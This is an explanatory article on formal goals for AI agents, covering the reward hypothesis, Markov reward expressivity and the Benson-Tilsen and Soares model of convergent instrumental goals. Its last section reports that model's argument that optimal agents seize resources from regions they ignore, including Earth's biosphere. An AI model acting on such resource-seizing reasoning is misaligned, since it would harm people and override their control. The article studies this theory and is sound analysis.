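# Goals for AI agents beyond maximizing expected summed reward

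## What expected reward maximization is and what it assumes

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, an artificial agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its designer has to specify what counts as doing well, usually by assigning a number, the reward, to every step and ranking agents by their expected sum of rewards. Nearly all of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from experience of reward, starts from that choice. But a designer may instead want the world to end up in a certain state regardless of what happens on the way, or want events to happen in a certain order, or want the worst moment of a run to be as mild as possible. Whether such a goal can be expressed as maximizing expected summed reward depends on the goal and on the details of the standard model.

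### The agent loop and the Markov decision process

At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) responds with the next observation. The sequence of observations and actions is the agent's *history*, often called a *trajectory*. The agent acts according to a *policy*, a rule that takes the current state or the whole history and gives the next action or a probability for each action.

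The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *Markov reward* likewise depends only on the latest step. In an MDP the agent observes the state. A robot in a maze usually does not, because it sees only the corridor ahead, and the door in front of it may look like five other doors. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) also covers this harder case. The agent then needs its history, or a probability for each state it might be in, and computing the best policy exactly is infeasible for all but small problems.

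The quantity to maximize is the expected *return*. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A column of five cells, an example Murphy also uses, illustrates this. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells (high, middle or low) and can move up or down. The run finishes when it enters either end of the column. Entering the bottom end gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that heads straight down gets a return of 1 from the low cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the high cell. If it starts in the middle and moves up once before heading down, the reward arrives two moves later and the return drops to $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the direct route is better. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes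 have a return of 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so the two actions tie in the middle cell, where both give 0.

The expectation averages the return over chance outcomes. If the floor is slippery and each move has a one-in-five chance of leaving the agent where it was, the expected returns of heading down fall to about 0.98, 0.86 and 0.75.

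Discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction has no end, provided the rewards are bounded, and sets how far ahead the agent looks. The quantity $1-\gamma$ can be read as the probability that everything stops at the next step, so at ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to an expected lifetime of about two seconds. For tasks without end, some researchers maximize the average reward per step instead. For tasks of known length, $\gamma = 1$ causes no problems. As the column shows, changing $\gamma$ can change which behaviour is best, so the discount factor is part of the goal, and the designer has to choose it along with the rewards.

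### Why a sum is easy to plan with

The return has a simple recursive structure:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Suppose an agent has reached some state and is choosing how to continue. The rewards it has already collected add the same amount to every option's total, so they cannot affect which option is best. For each option, the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. The best way to continue therefore depends only on the present state, and two agents that reached it by different routes should do the same thing from there.

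The Bellman equation turns this observation into a condition on numbers. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In this equation, the value of a state is the reward from the best action now plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Although the equation refers only to the next step, it determines value over the entire future.

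The equation also gives a way to compute the values. We start with a guess for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, take the results as the new guesses, and repeat. In the column, starting from zeros with $\gamma = 0.9$, the values for the high, middle and low cells go from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), then to (0, 0.9, 1), then to (0.81, 0.9, 1), where they stay. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below one percent of its starting size within 44 sweeps. Once the values are right, the agent needs no further planning, because in each state it can just take the action that attains the maximum.

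Working backward through three cells, two actions and twenty steps takes 120 one-step calculations. Listing whole courses of action instead would mean listing about a million sequences, because each of the twenty moves has two options, and chance would multiply the possible histories further.

Learning benefits in the same way. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still correct its estimates after every single move:

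$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and an estimate that includes one more step of experience. Without the recursion, the agent would have to finish each run before scoring it, then average the scores over many runs. Murphy describes this as a much noisier way to learn.

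All of this assumes that the reward does not depend on earlier steps. If the agent in the column instead starts in the middle and succeeds by reaching the bottom end after visiting the high cell, the right move from the middle cell is up before that visit and down after it. The cell alone no longer determines the best move, so a Bellman equation over cells cannot produce a correct policy.

*State augmentation* fixes this by adding a record of the past to the state. One extra bit ("has visited the high cell") turns three inner states into six, and the Bellman equation works again. But the number of states grows quickly. A goal with ten such requirements, in no particular order, can need $2^{10} = 1024$ copies of every state. A goal that depends on the past in some arbitrary way may need a separate state for every history, which removes the advantage of using states instead of histories. Even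 the standard problem takes a lot of computation when the state has many components (thirty on-off switches make over a billion states), and practitioners then use approximations. Every alternative to summed reward raises the question of how general a goal can become before no usable procedure can pursue it.

### Expected utility without a sum

People often defend reward maximization by appeal to a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem is more broadly about preferences over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it has four axioms. The examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), except for the fruit example, which comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

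- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. A person who can neither rank teaching two people to read against helping two people live to sixty, nor call it a tie, violates this.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who trades A for B, B for C, and then pays a dollar to trade C for A is back at the start, a dollar poorer.
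- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking as it was. A person who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer a coin flip for apple or chocolate to the same flip for banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Death may look too bad to trade off against ten dollars at any odds, yet people cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

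An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Suppose a traveller likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can be 0, 0.75 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5, but Bangkok's utility is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

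The independence and continuity axioms are needed to justify comparing gambles by their average utility. With only completeness and transitivity, finitely many outcomes can be numbered in order of preference, but averages of those numbers are meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

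Not everyone accepts the axioms as conditions of rationality. The best-known challenge, the Allais paradox, concerns independence. Many people prefer a sure $2400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2500, a 66 percent chance of $2400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33 percent chance of $2500 to a 34 percent chance of $2400. The two choices differ only in a 66 percent chance of an outcome that both options share, which is $2400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared outcome should not affect which option people prefer. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these preferences are irrational or the axiom should be rejected.

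The theorem doesn't involve time. Its outcomes can be holidays, final states of the universe or complete histories. If they are histories, the theorem yields a *history utility*, which assigns one number to each whole course of events. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this number is a sum over steps.

In the column, the detour goal gives utility 1 to every history that passes through the high cell and then reaches the bottom end, and 0 to every other history. Ranking lotteries by their expected utility satisfies all four axioms, but no discounted Markov reward defined on the cells alone ranks policies in the same way. A finite MDP with such a reward always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, and no policy of that kind achieves the detour. If the fixed action in the middle is down, the agent never visits the high cell, and if it is up, the agent never reaches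 the bottom.

Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always force a history utility into the form of a sum. Let the reward for a step be the change in utility that the step brings about:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h \cdot t$ is the same history with the step $t$ added. Summed along a history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole minus that of the empty history. But this reward depends on everything that has happened, so in general it takes a complete memory to compute, and the one-step planning of the Bellman equation is gone. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, preferences must satisfy a further axiom about how they carry over from one step to the next.

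Expected summed reward is therefore a special case of expected utility over histories. The reward hypothesis is the claim that this special case is enough. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Sutton's 2004 version holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as trying to maximize the expected total of a single incoming number, the reward. Whether a single number can adequately represent several competing aims is a separate dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences make the hypothesis true, without affirming or rejecting it.

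### Three ways to depart from the standard

Expected summed reward scores single steps. Alternatives can score only the final state, the whole history, or even the policy itself. "Visit all parts of the building equally often on average" is a goal about the policy, since a single run can't show whether the agent achieves it. Scoring final states or histories and then taking the expectation is compatible with all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so such a goal is as "rational" in their sense as summed reward.

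A goal can also differ in how it combines the rewards. It can use the best or worst reward along a history instead of the sum, or replace the expectation with a risk measure, a number that also reflects how widely the returns vary. It can also keep several rewards as a vector and never merge them. Such goals may require memory even in tiny problems. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If the penalty on variance is heavy enough, the agent does best by choosing the opposite of what chance gave it, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first reward. Such goals also raise doubts about the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues connect the independence axiom with risk-averse goals and goals that have several objectives.

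The remaining departure is to drop maximization. An agent can use an ordinary score without seeking the policy that maximizes it. It might instead accept a policy that is good enough, or pick at random among the better ones.

The sections below follow these departures, after first settling which goals can be rewritten as summed reward after all.

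## When a goal can be rewritten as a sum of rewards

Testing whether a goal fits the standard model requires a definition of "goal" that does not already mention rewards. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to a particular environment. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each history of $n$ steps. One policy is better than another if, from some $n$ onward, its distribution always ranks higher. This definition covers both tasks with a deadline and tasks that never end.

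A ranking that satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms has a utility function $u$ over histories, and $u$ is a discounted sum of Markov rewards exactly when the ranking also satisfies one more axiom.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

The extra axiom compares the sizes of preferences without assigning them numbers. Suppose someone is indifferent between a coin flip for W or Z and a coin flip for X or Y. Then $u(W)+u(Z)=u(X)+u(Y)$, so W is better than X by as much as Y is better than Z. Bets with unequal odds can similarly show that one difference is half or a third of another.

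Now let $X$ and $Y$ be two possible futures (distributions over histories), let $t$ be a single step, and write $t \cdot X$ for the step $t$ followed by $X$. The axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*, requires every step to have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $X$ and $Y$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot X)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,Y \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot Y)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,X$$

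where $\sim$ means indifference. In words, putting the step $t$ in front of both futures multiplies the gap between them by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t)=1$, both sides are fair coin flips between X and Y, and they differ only in which future has to wait for $t$. The axiom then requires the agent not to care which one waits, even if X is far better than Y. If $\gamma(t)=1/2$, the step halves the gap.

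The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$, both depending only on the step $t$, such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with $u = 0$ for the empty history. The proof that the axioms lead to this equation is short. Choose $u$ so that the empty history has utility 0, and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the one-step history $t$. Then put $X=h$ and $Y=$ the empty history into the axiom. The left side has utility $u(t\cdot h)/(1+\gamma(t))$ and the right side has utility $(r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h))/(1+\gamma(t))$. Multiplying both by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives the equation.

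Over three steps the equation expands to $r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$. This is the ordinary discounted return if $\gamma$ is the same number below 1 for every step, and a plain total if $\gamma$ is always 1, which also covers rankings by average reward. A step with discount 0 cuts off everything after it, as the end of an episode does. Complete preferences also determine the discount. Repeating a step has utility $u(t\cdot t)=(1+\gamma(t))\,r(t)$, so unless $r(t)$ is 0, the discount can be calculated from how much better or worse it is to take the step twice than once. Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that sorts one-step histories and doubled steps by preference and then looks for break-even gambles. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of observation-action pairs.

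The theorem builds on axioms from *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which shows that a fixed discount can't represent every reasonable ranking. Its counterexample is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path forever has utility 100, staying on the high path 50, and staying on the middle path 0. Some routes that jump down also have assigned utilities. With $\gamma=0.9$ and one state per path, the rewards that fit the low path and the jumping routes give staying high a value of −30 and staying in the middle −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one. The same reversal happens for every fixed discount below 1. Pitis added three axioms to the classical four. The most important, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank its plans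 the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The resulting discount varies with state and action, and can exceed 1 at some steps as long as the weight on the distant future shrinks toward zero.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derived the same kind of equation from one added axiom, memorylessness. It requires that the agent's preference between two futures from a state not depend on how it reached that state. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the discount at 1 and yields a plain sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that Temporal γ-Indifference amounts to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ may be any positive number, and to additivity if $\gamma(t)$ is always 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps memorylessness but drops continuity. The reward then becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority, using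 later numbers only to break ties.

### A goal with no Markov reward

Sensible goals that violate the new axiom are easy to find. For example, a courier makes two round trips from a depot, each to place A or place B, and the goal is to visit both. The histories AB and BA have utility 1, and AA and BB have utility 0. Each step consists of leaving the depot for A or B and includes no record of the earlier trip.

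Suppose a Markov reward and discount did exist. For the two histories that begin with A, the theorem's equation gives

$$u(AA)=r(A)+\gamma(A)\,u(A)=0, \qquad u(AB)=r(A)+\gamma(A)\,u(B)=1$$

Subtracting gives $\gamma(A)\,[u(B)-u(A)]=1$. Since a discount cannot be negative, $u(A)$ must be below $u(B)$. For the two histories that begin with B,

$$u(BB)=r(B)+\gamma(B)\,u(B)=0, \qquad u(BA)=r(B)+\gamma(B)\,u(A)=1$$

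and subtracting gives $\gamma(B)\,[u(A)-u(B)]=1$, so $u(A)$ must be above $u(B)$. Both cannot hold, so no Markov reward and discount exist. The exact scores don't matter. The contradiction appears whenever AB beats AA and BA beats BB.

Like any ranking by expected history utility, the courier's goal satisfies the four classical axioms. But it violates memorylessness, because a second trip to B is worth something only if the first trip went to A. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. If the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, they argue, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. The courier example shows that this analogy is weak. Knowing that the courier is at the depot is enough to predict where the next trip will lead, but the value of that trip also depends on where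 the first one went.

### Buying the sum back with memory

The change-in-utility reward from the previous section, $r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, turns even the courier's goal into a sum. If both one-trip histories have utility 0, the first trip earns nothing, and the second earns 1 if it goes to the other place and 0 if it goes to the same one. If they have utility 1/2 instead, the first trip earns 1/2, and the second earns 1/2 or −1/2. Either way, the total is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a designer can pick whichever version gives the agent more useful feedback along the way.

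In both versions the reward for the second trip depends on the first, so the state must record where the first trip went. State augmentation does this by replacing the single state "at the depot" with three: no trip yet, last trip to A, and last trip to B. The reward is Markov on these three states.

The more distinctions a goal makes between histories, the more memory it needs. Pitis describes a general construction that puts two histories in the same class if they end in the same state and the agent would rank all ways of continuing identically after either one. Each class then becomes one new state. If the courier has no deadline, four classes are enough, one for each set of places visited so far. A finite automaton can keep this record, which is how the reward machines in a later section work. For an arbitrary history utility, the number of classes can be infinite even in an environment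 with one state.

The agent also needs the memory, even if someone else computes the reward. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and uses those observations to set rewards. A designer who records the trips can reward the courier correctly. But a courier who cannot tell the second trip from the first, and goes to A with probability $p$ each time, visits both places with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half.

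Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a history utility of this kind. The designer gives one score to a complete response, for example 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 otherwise. Each step adds a token (a word or piece of a word), and no token has a fixed worth. The score is a Markov reward if the state is the entire text so far, because every token can earn 0 except the last, which earns the score. Augmenting the state in this way requires nothing extra, since the model already takes the preceding text as input.

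The states in this case form a tree, because each text can arise in only one way. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that in a tree-shaped environment where the agent receives no reward after reaching the end of a branch, a designer can transform the returns in any way and still have a Markov reward. The drawback is the number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Since no two histories lead to the same state, the Bellman equation can't reduce the computation by pooling them. Training has to use sampled responses and rely on the network to generalize between similar texts.

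### Goals stated as policies

A designer may find it more natural to state directly which behaviour is acceptable. Abel and colleagues take a known, finite environment with a fixed discount and consider three ways to state a task there:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, so that the designer can, for instance, rank reaching a goal safely within thirty steps above reaching a halfway point within twenty.

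The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same return from the start state and every other policy has a lower return. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

Two small counterexamples show why. Both have a left state and a right state, with actions 1 and 2 in each. In the *steady-state* example, the agent starts on the left, and action 2 keeps it there. The designer accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. An agent with that policy never reaches the right state, so it has the same history as an agent that would take action 2 in both states. The two policies have the same return under every reward, so no reward can make just one of them acceptable.

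In the *entailment* example, the agent passes through both states, and the designer accepts exactly the two policies that take different actions in them, "1 then 2" and "2 then 1". If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" are also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude them. The same problem arises in a grid world when the task is "always move in the same direction". Four policies are acceptable, but any reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to go up in some cells and right in others.

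Bowling and colleagues trace the two failures to different causes. The steady-state task violates none of the five axioms, but it conflicts with their starting assumption that the ranking of policies follows from the histories those policies produce. Under that assumption, two policies with identical histories must tie. Memory can't help, because the histories contain no difference to remember. A designer might still care about the unreached state, perhaps because the model of the environment could be wrong. The designer can then set a higher reward for action 1 on the right. This changes nothing in the original environment, but it favours the intended policy in any environment where the agent reaches that state.

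The entailment task violates Temporal γ-Indifference for the same reason as the courier's goal. Action 2 must be the better choice on the right after action 1 on the left, but the worse choice after action 2 on the left. Recording the earlier action in the state removes the violation. Of the two counterexamples, therefore, only entailment shows a limit on what Markov rewards can express about outcomes.

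Some tasks can't be expressed with Markov rewards, but whether a given task can be is fairly easy to compute. To find a policy's return, multiply the reward for each state-action pair by the expected discounted number of visits to that pair, then add the results. For a fixed policy the visits are known numbers, so the return is linear in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues compute the visits for every acceptable policy and for every neighbour that differs from an acceptable policy by one action in one state. A linear program then finds rewards that give all acceptable policies equal returns and maximize the margin by which those returns exceed every neighbour's. A Markov reward can express the task exactly when this margin is positive. The procedure takes polynomial time for all three kinds of task, although a full ordering of policies can be long to state, since ten states with two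 actions each already allow 1024 deterministic policies. If the designer restricts rewards to a finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known or expected.

The same group also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and applied the test. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More tasks were expressible under a looser criterion, which requires acceptable policies to beat all the others but lets them differ in value among themselves. For example, a designer might accept every policy in a two-state environment except "2 then 2". No reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, but a slightly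 lower reward for action 2 in both states puts the fourth policy last.

These results depend on the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may be unable to express the task as a reward.

### Two meanings of "express a goal"

Researchers who disagree about the reward hypothesis may be using different standards of success. On the weaker standard, a reward expresses a goal if it makes the right policy optimal. This is trivial for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, the designer can give +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the policy, so the agent has nothing to work out. Bowling and colleagues object to purely behavioural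 definitions of a goal partly for this reason, since intelligence then amounts to carrying out a given policy.

Even the weaker standard cannot always be met if the right policy has to be the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of every policy that uses only permitted actions, for some list of permitted actions in each state. This includes policies that choose among those actions at random. No Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the unique best policy, because if the mixture is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

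On the stronger standard, a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies, including mediocre and bad ones, in the order the designer intended. Skalse and Abate prefer this standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. In robotics, for example, training usually stops at a suboptimal policy, and which one depends on how the reward ranks the suboptimal policies. A reward that is right only about the best policy therefore gives no assurance about the policy that training produces.

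The courier shows how this can go wrong. Give a trip to A reward 0.9 and discount 1, and give a trip to B reward 1 and discount 0, so that nothing after a trip to B counts. The histories then have these totals:

| History | Visits both places? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AB | yes | 1.9 |
| AA | no | 1.8 |
| BA | yes | 1.0 |
| BB | no | 1.0 |

A courier that maximizes the reward visits both places. One that falls just short of the maximum goes to A twice. This is a failure, but it gets much more reward than BA, which is a success.

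Pitis found the same gap in general form. For any preferences that satisfy his seven axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any fixed discount $\gamma$ below 1, there is exactly one reward function under which the optimal values equal the true utilities:

$$R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$$

Here $U^*(s,a)$ is the true utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and $U^*(s')$ is the utility of acting optimally from the next state. The optimal policy is therefore correct, even on the cliff. But the suboptimal paths there are still ranked in the wrong order, and an agent that gets closer to the maximum value can move further from the maximum utility.

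One could object that a reward needs to correctly order only the policies that training might plausibly produce, since confusing two absurd policies does no harm. Skalse and Abate answer that only a correct ordering of all policies robustly guarantees the right order among the plausible ones. Because designers seldom know in advance where training will stop, this is a good reason to require the full ordering as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that every error in the ordering matters. If the full ordering is required, most risk-sensitive goals and most ways of trading off several objectives have no Markov reward. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent would lose by pursuing the closest Markov reward instead.

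## Goals over the final state of the universe: the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model

A goal over final states assigns a number to the state in which a history ends, regardless of what happened on the way. The best-known formal treatment of such goals is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), which uses a mathematical model to check an argument about AI risk in a simple setting. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable AI systems would, whatever their design, have reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom later called such aims *convergent instrumental goals*, because they are useful for a wide range of final goals. According to the paper's announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions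 they are indifferent to, provided the resources are worth extracting, though the theorems depend on more conditions than this summary includes.

### The model

The universe consists of $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in a state $s_i$ from a finite set, and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for it. A transition function $T_i(a_i, s_i)$ gives the region's next state. An action in one region never directly changes the state of another.

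Resources connect the regions. The agent splits some or all of its resources among the regions, and the actions available in a region depend on what the agent allocates there. An action can use up its resources, return them, or produce new ones. At the next step, the agent has whatever it left unallocated plus whatever its actions returned or produced. Resources can include fuel, machines, and techniques. The model can represent space travel, for example, by giving actions in a distant region no effect until the agent obtains and spends certain resources. Every region also has an action called HALT, which needs no resources.

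A *strategy* is a finite list of actions and allocations that ends with HALT in every region. It is *feasible* if, at every step, the agent has the resources that the strategy allocates, and those resources permit the actions. Since the world is deterministic, each feasible strategy produces exactly one history. The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest utility, where the utility of a history with states $\bar{s}^0, \dots, \bar{s}^k$ is

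$$U(\bar{s}^0,\dots,\bar{s}^k) = U(\bar{s}^k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i^k)$$

In the paper's words, "the value of a history is the value of its final state". That value is summed over regions of space, not over time.

The agent's goal in this paper depends only on the final state of the universe. The result is easy to misremember as covering arbitrary utilities over histories, which would make it far more general. Some philosophers instead mistake the goal for a sum over time. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the agent as maximizing total utility across all time steps. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, groups the paper with theorems that assume a discounted sum of rewards.

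A designer can still rewrite this goal as summed reward, using the change-in-utility reward from the earlier sections. Here that reward is Markov without added memory, because $U$ depends only on the current state. The discount factor has to be 1, since a lower one would make the total reward depend on when each change happens. An undiscounted Markov reward can therefore express any final-state goal, as long as the agent observes the full state, including its own resources.

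Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with the *Bit Universe*. Each region has $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At every step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit in a region from 0 to 1 or back. The utility is the number of ones at the end, with each one in region $i$ weighted by $w_i \ge 0$.

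### Cheap lunches and the three theorems

The theorems use four definitions.

- A *null action* yields no resources beyond those the agent put in.
- The agent is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region.
- A *cheap lunch* is a strategy for a single region that returns everything the agent puts in at every step, and at some step yields something new.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

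Burning a bit is a free lunch because it needs no energy and yields one unit. The definition counts only what happens to the agent's pool, so it ignores the loss of the bit. In the same sense, a forest is a free lunch for an agent that can burn it. The definition is also stricter than the paper's own example of a cheap lunch, building solar panels, because it requires every step to return what went in, and panels use up energy at first and return it later.

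*Theorem 1.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there. Then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region $i$.

To prove this, we keep the optimal strategy's actions outside region $i$ and replace its actions inside $i$ with the cheap lunch. The lunch returns whatever it borrows, so the agent's pool is never smaller than before and the rest of the strategy still works. Every other region ends in the same state, and the state of $i$ doesn't matter, so the utility is unchanged. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it is compatible with any strategy.

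*Theorem 2.* Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without resources from $i$. Suppose the agent is indifferent to $i$, and a cheap lunch in $i$ provides the resources for a strategy in the other regions with utility greater than $u$. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in $i$.

A strategy with only null actions in $i$ gains nothing there, so it gets at most $u$ from the other regions. Combining the lunch with the better strategy gets more than $u$ from those regions, and region $i$ adds the same constant either way. A strategy with only null actions in $i$ therefore cannot be optimal.

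Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about region $i$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of $U_i$. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if the better strategy elsewhere is worth more than $u + \Delta_i$.

At worst, taking the lunch leaves region $i$ in its worst state when abstaining would have left it in its best. The agent then loses $\Delta_i$ in utility there, which is less than it gains elsewhere.

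Theorem 1 shows only that taking resources does no harm to the agent's goal, while Theorems 2 and 3 show that an optimal agent must take some. But a single non-null action satisfies each conclusion. The theorems therefore don't establish the paper's broader claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", which gets most of its support from the Bit Universe.

In this example, two regions have four bits each. Region $a$ has weight 1 and starts with four zeros. Region $h$, where we can imagine people living, starts with four ones. The agent has no energy, so it must burn something before it can turn zeros in $a$ into ones. The table shows the agent's best result for three levels of burning in $h$.

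| Bits burned in $h$ | Bits burned in $a$ | Ones in $a$ at the end | Utility if $h$ has weight 0 | Utility if $h$ has weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent ignores $h$, burning all of it doubles the utility. With a weight of 0.25, the four ones in $h$ are worth 1 in total, but burning them still gives a higher utility, 4 rather than 3. Theorem 3 predicts this, since the strategy elsewhere is worth 4, which is more than $u + \Delta_h = 2 + 1$. Sparing $h$ is better when its weight exceeds 0.5, which in this case is also where the theorem's condition stops holding.

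Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. If $h$ is the only region the agent ignores, and the other regions contain at least $m$ zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in $h$ or all but one. If two bits remained unburned, the agent could use their energy to improve another region. If the agent gives $h$ a positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one zero there, because if two remained, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent never leaves $h$ alone, whatever its values. But if $h$ already has four ones and its weight is above 0.5, the agent doesn't touch it, because the region is already as the agent wants it.

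Benson-Tilsen and Soares also respond to Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent can collect the resources elsewhere and Earth's too. It would have reason to spare Earth only if stripping the biosphere used more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, since each square meter of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in biomass. Similarly, the agent in their model trades with people only as long as trade brings it more than taking what they have.

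The reply to Tipler assumes that the agent's goal always leaves room for improvement. If the example had a third region of four bits that the agent also ignores, the agent could fill $a$ by burning that region instead of $h$. Then $u$ would reach 4 without $h$, and nothing from $h$ could raise it further. Theorem 1 would still apply, so burning $h$ would remain optimal, but Theorem 2 would not, and sparing $h$ would also be optimal.

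### What the proofs need from the sum over regions

A sum over regions is a strong assumption that rules out, for example, wanting two regions to match. The proofs are short, so it is easy to check whether the theorems depend on this assumption. The check that follows and the later one for whole paths are the author's own analysis, not published results.

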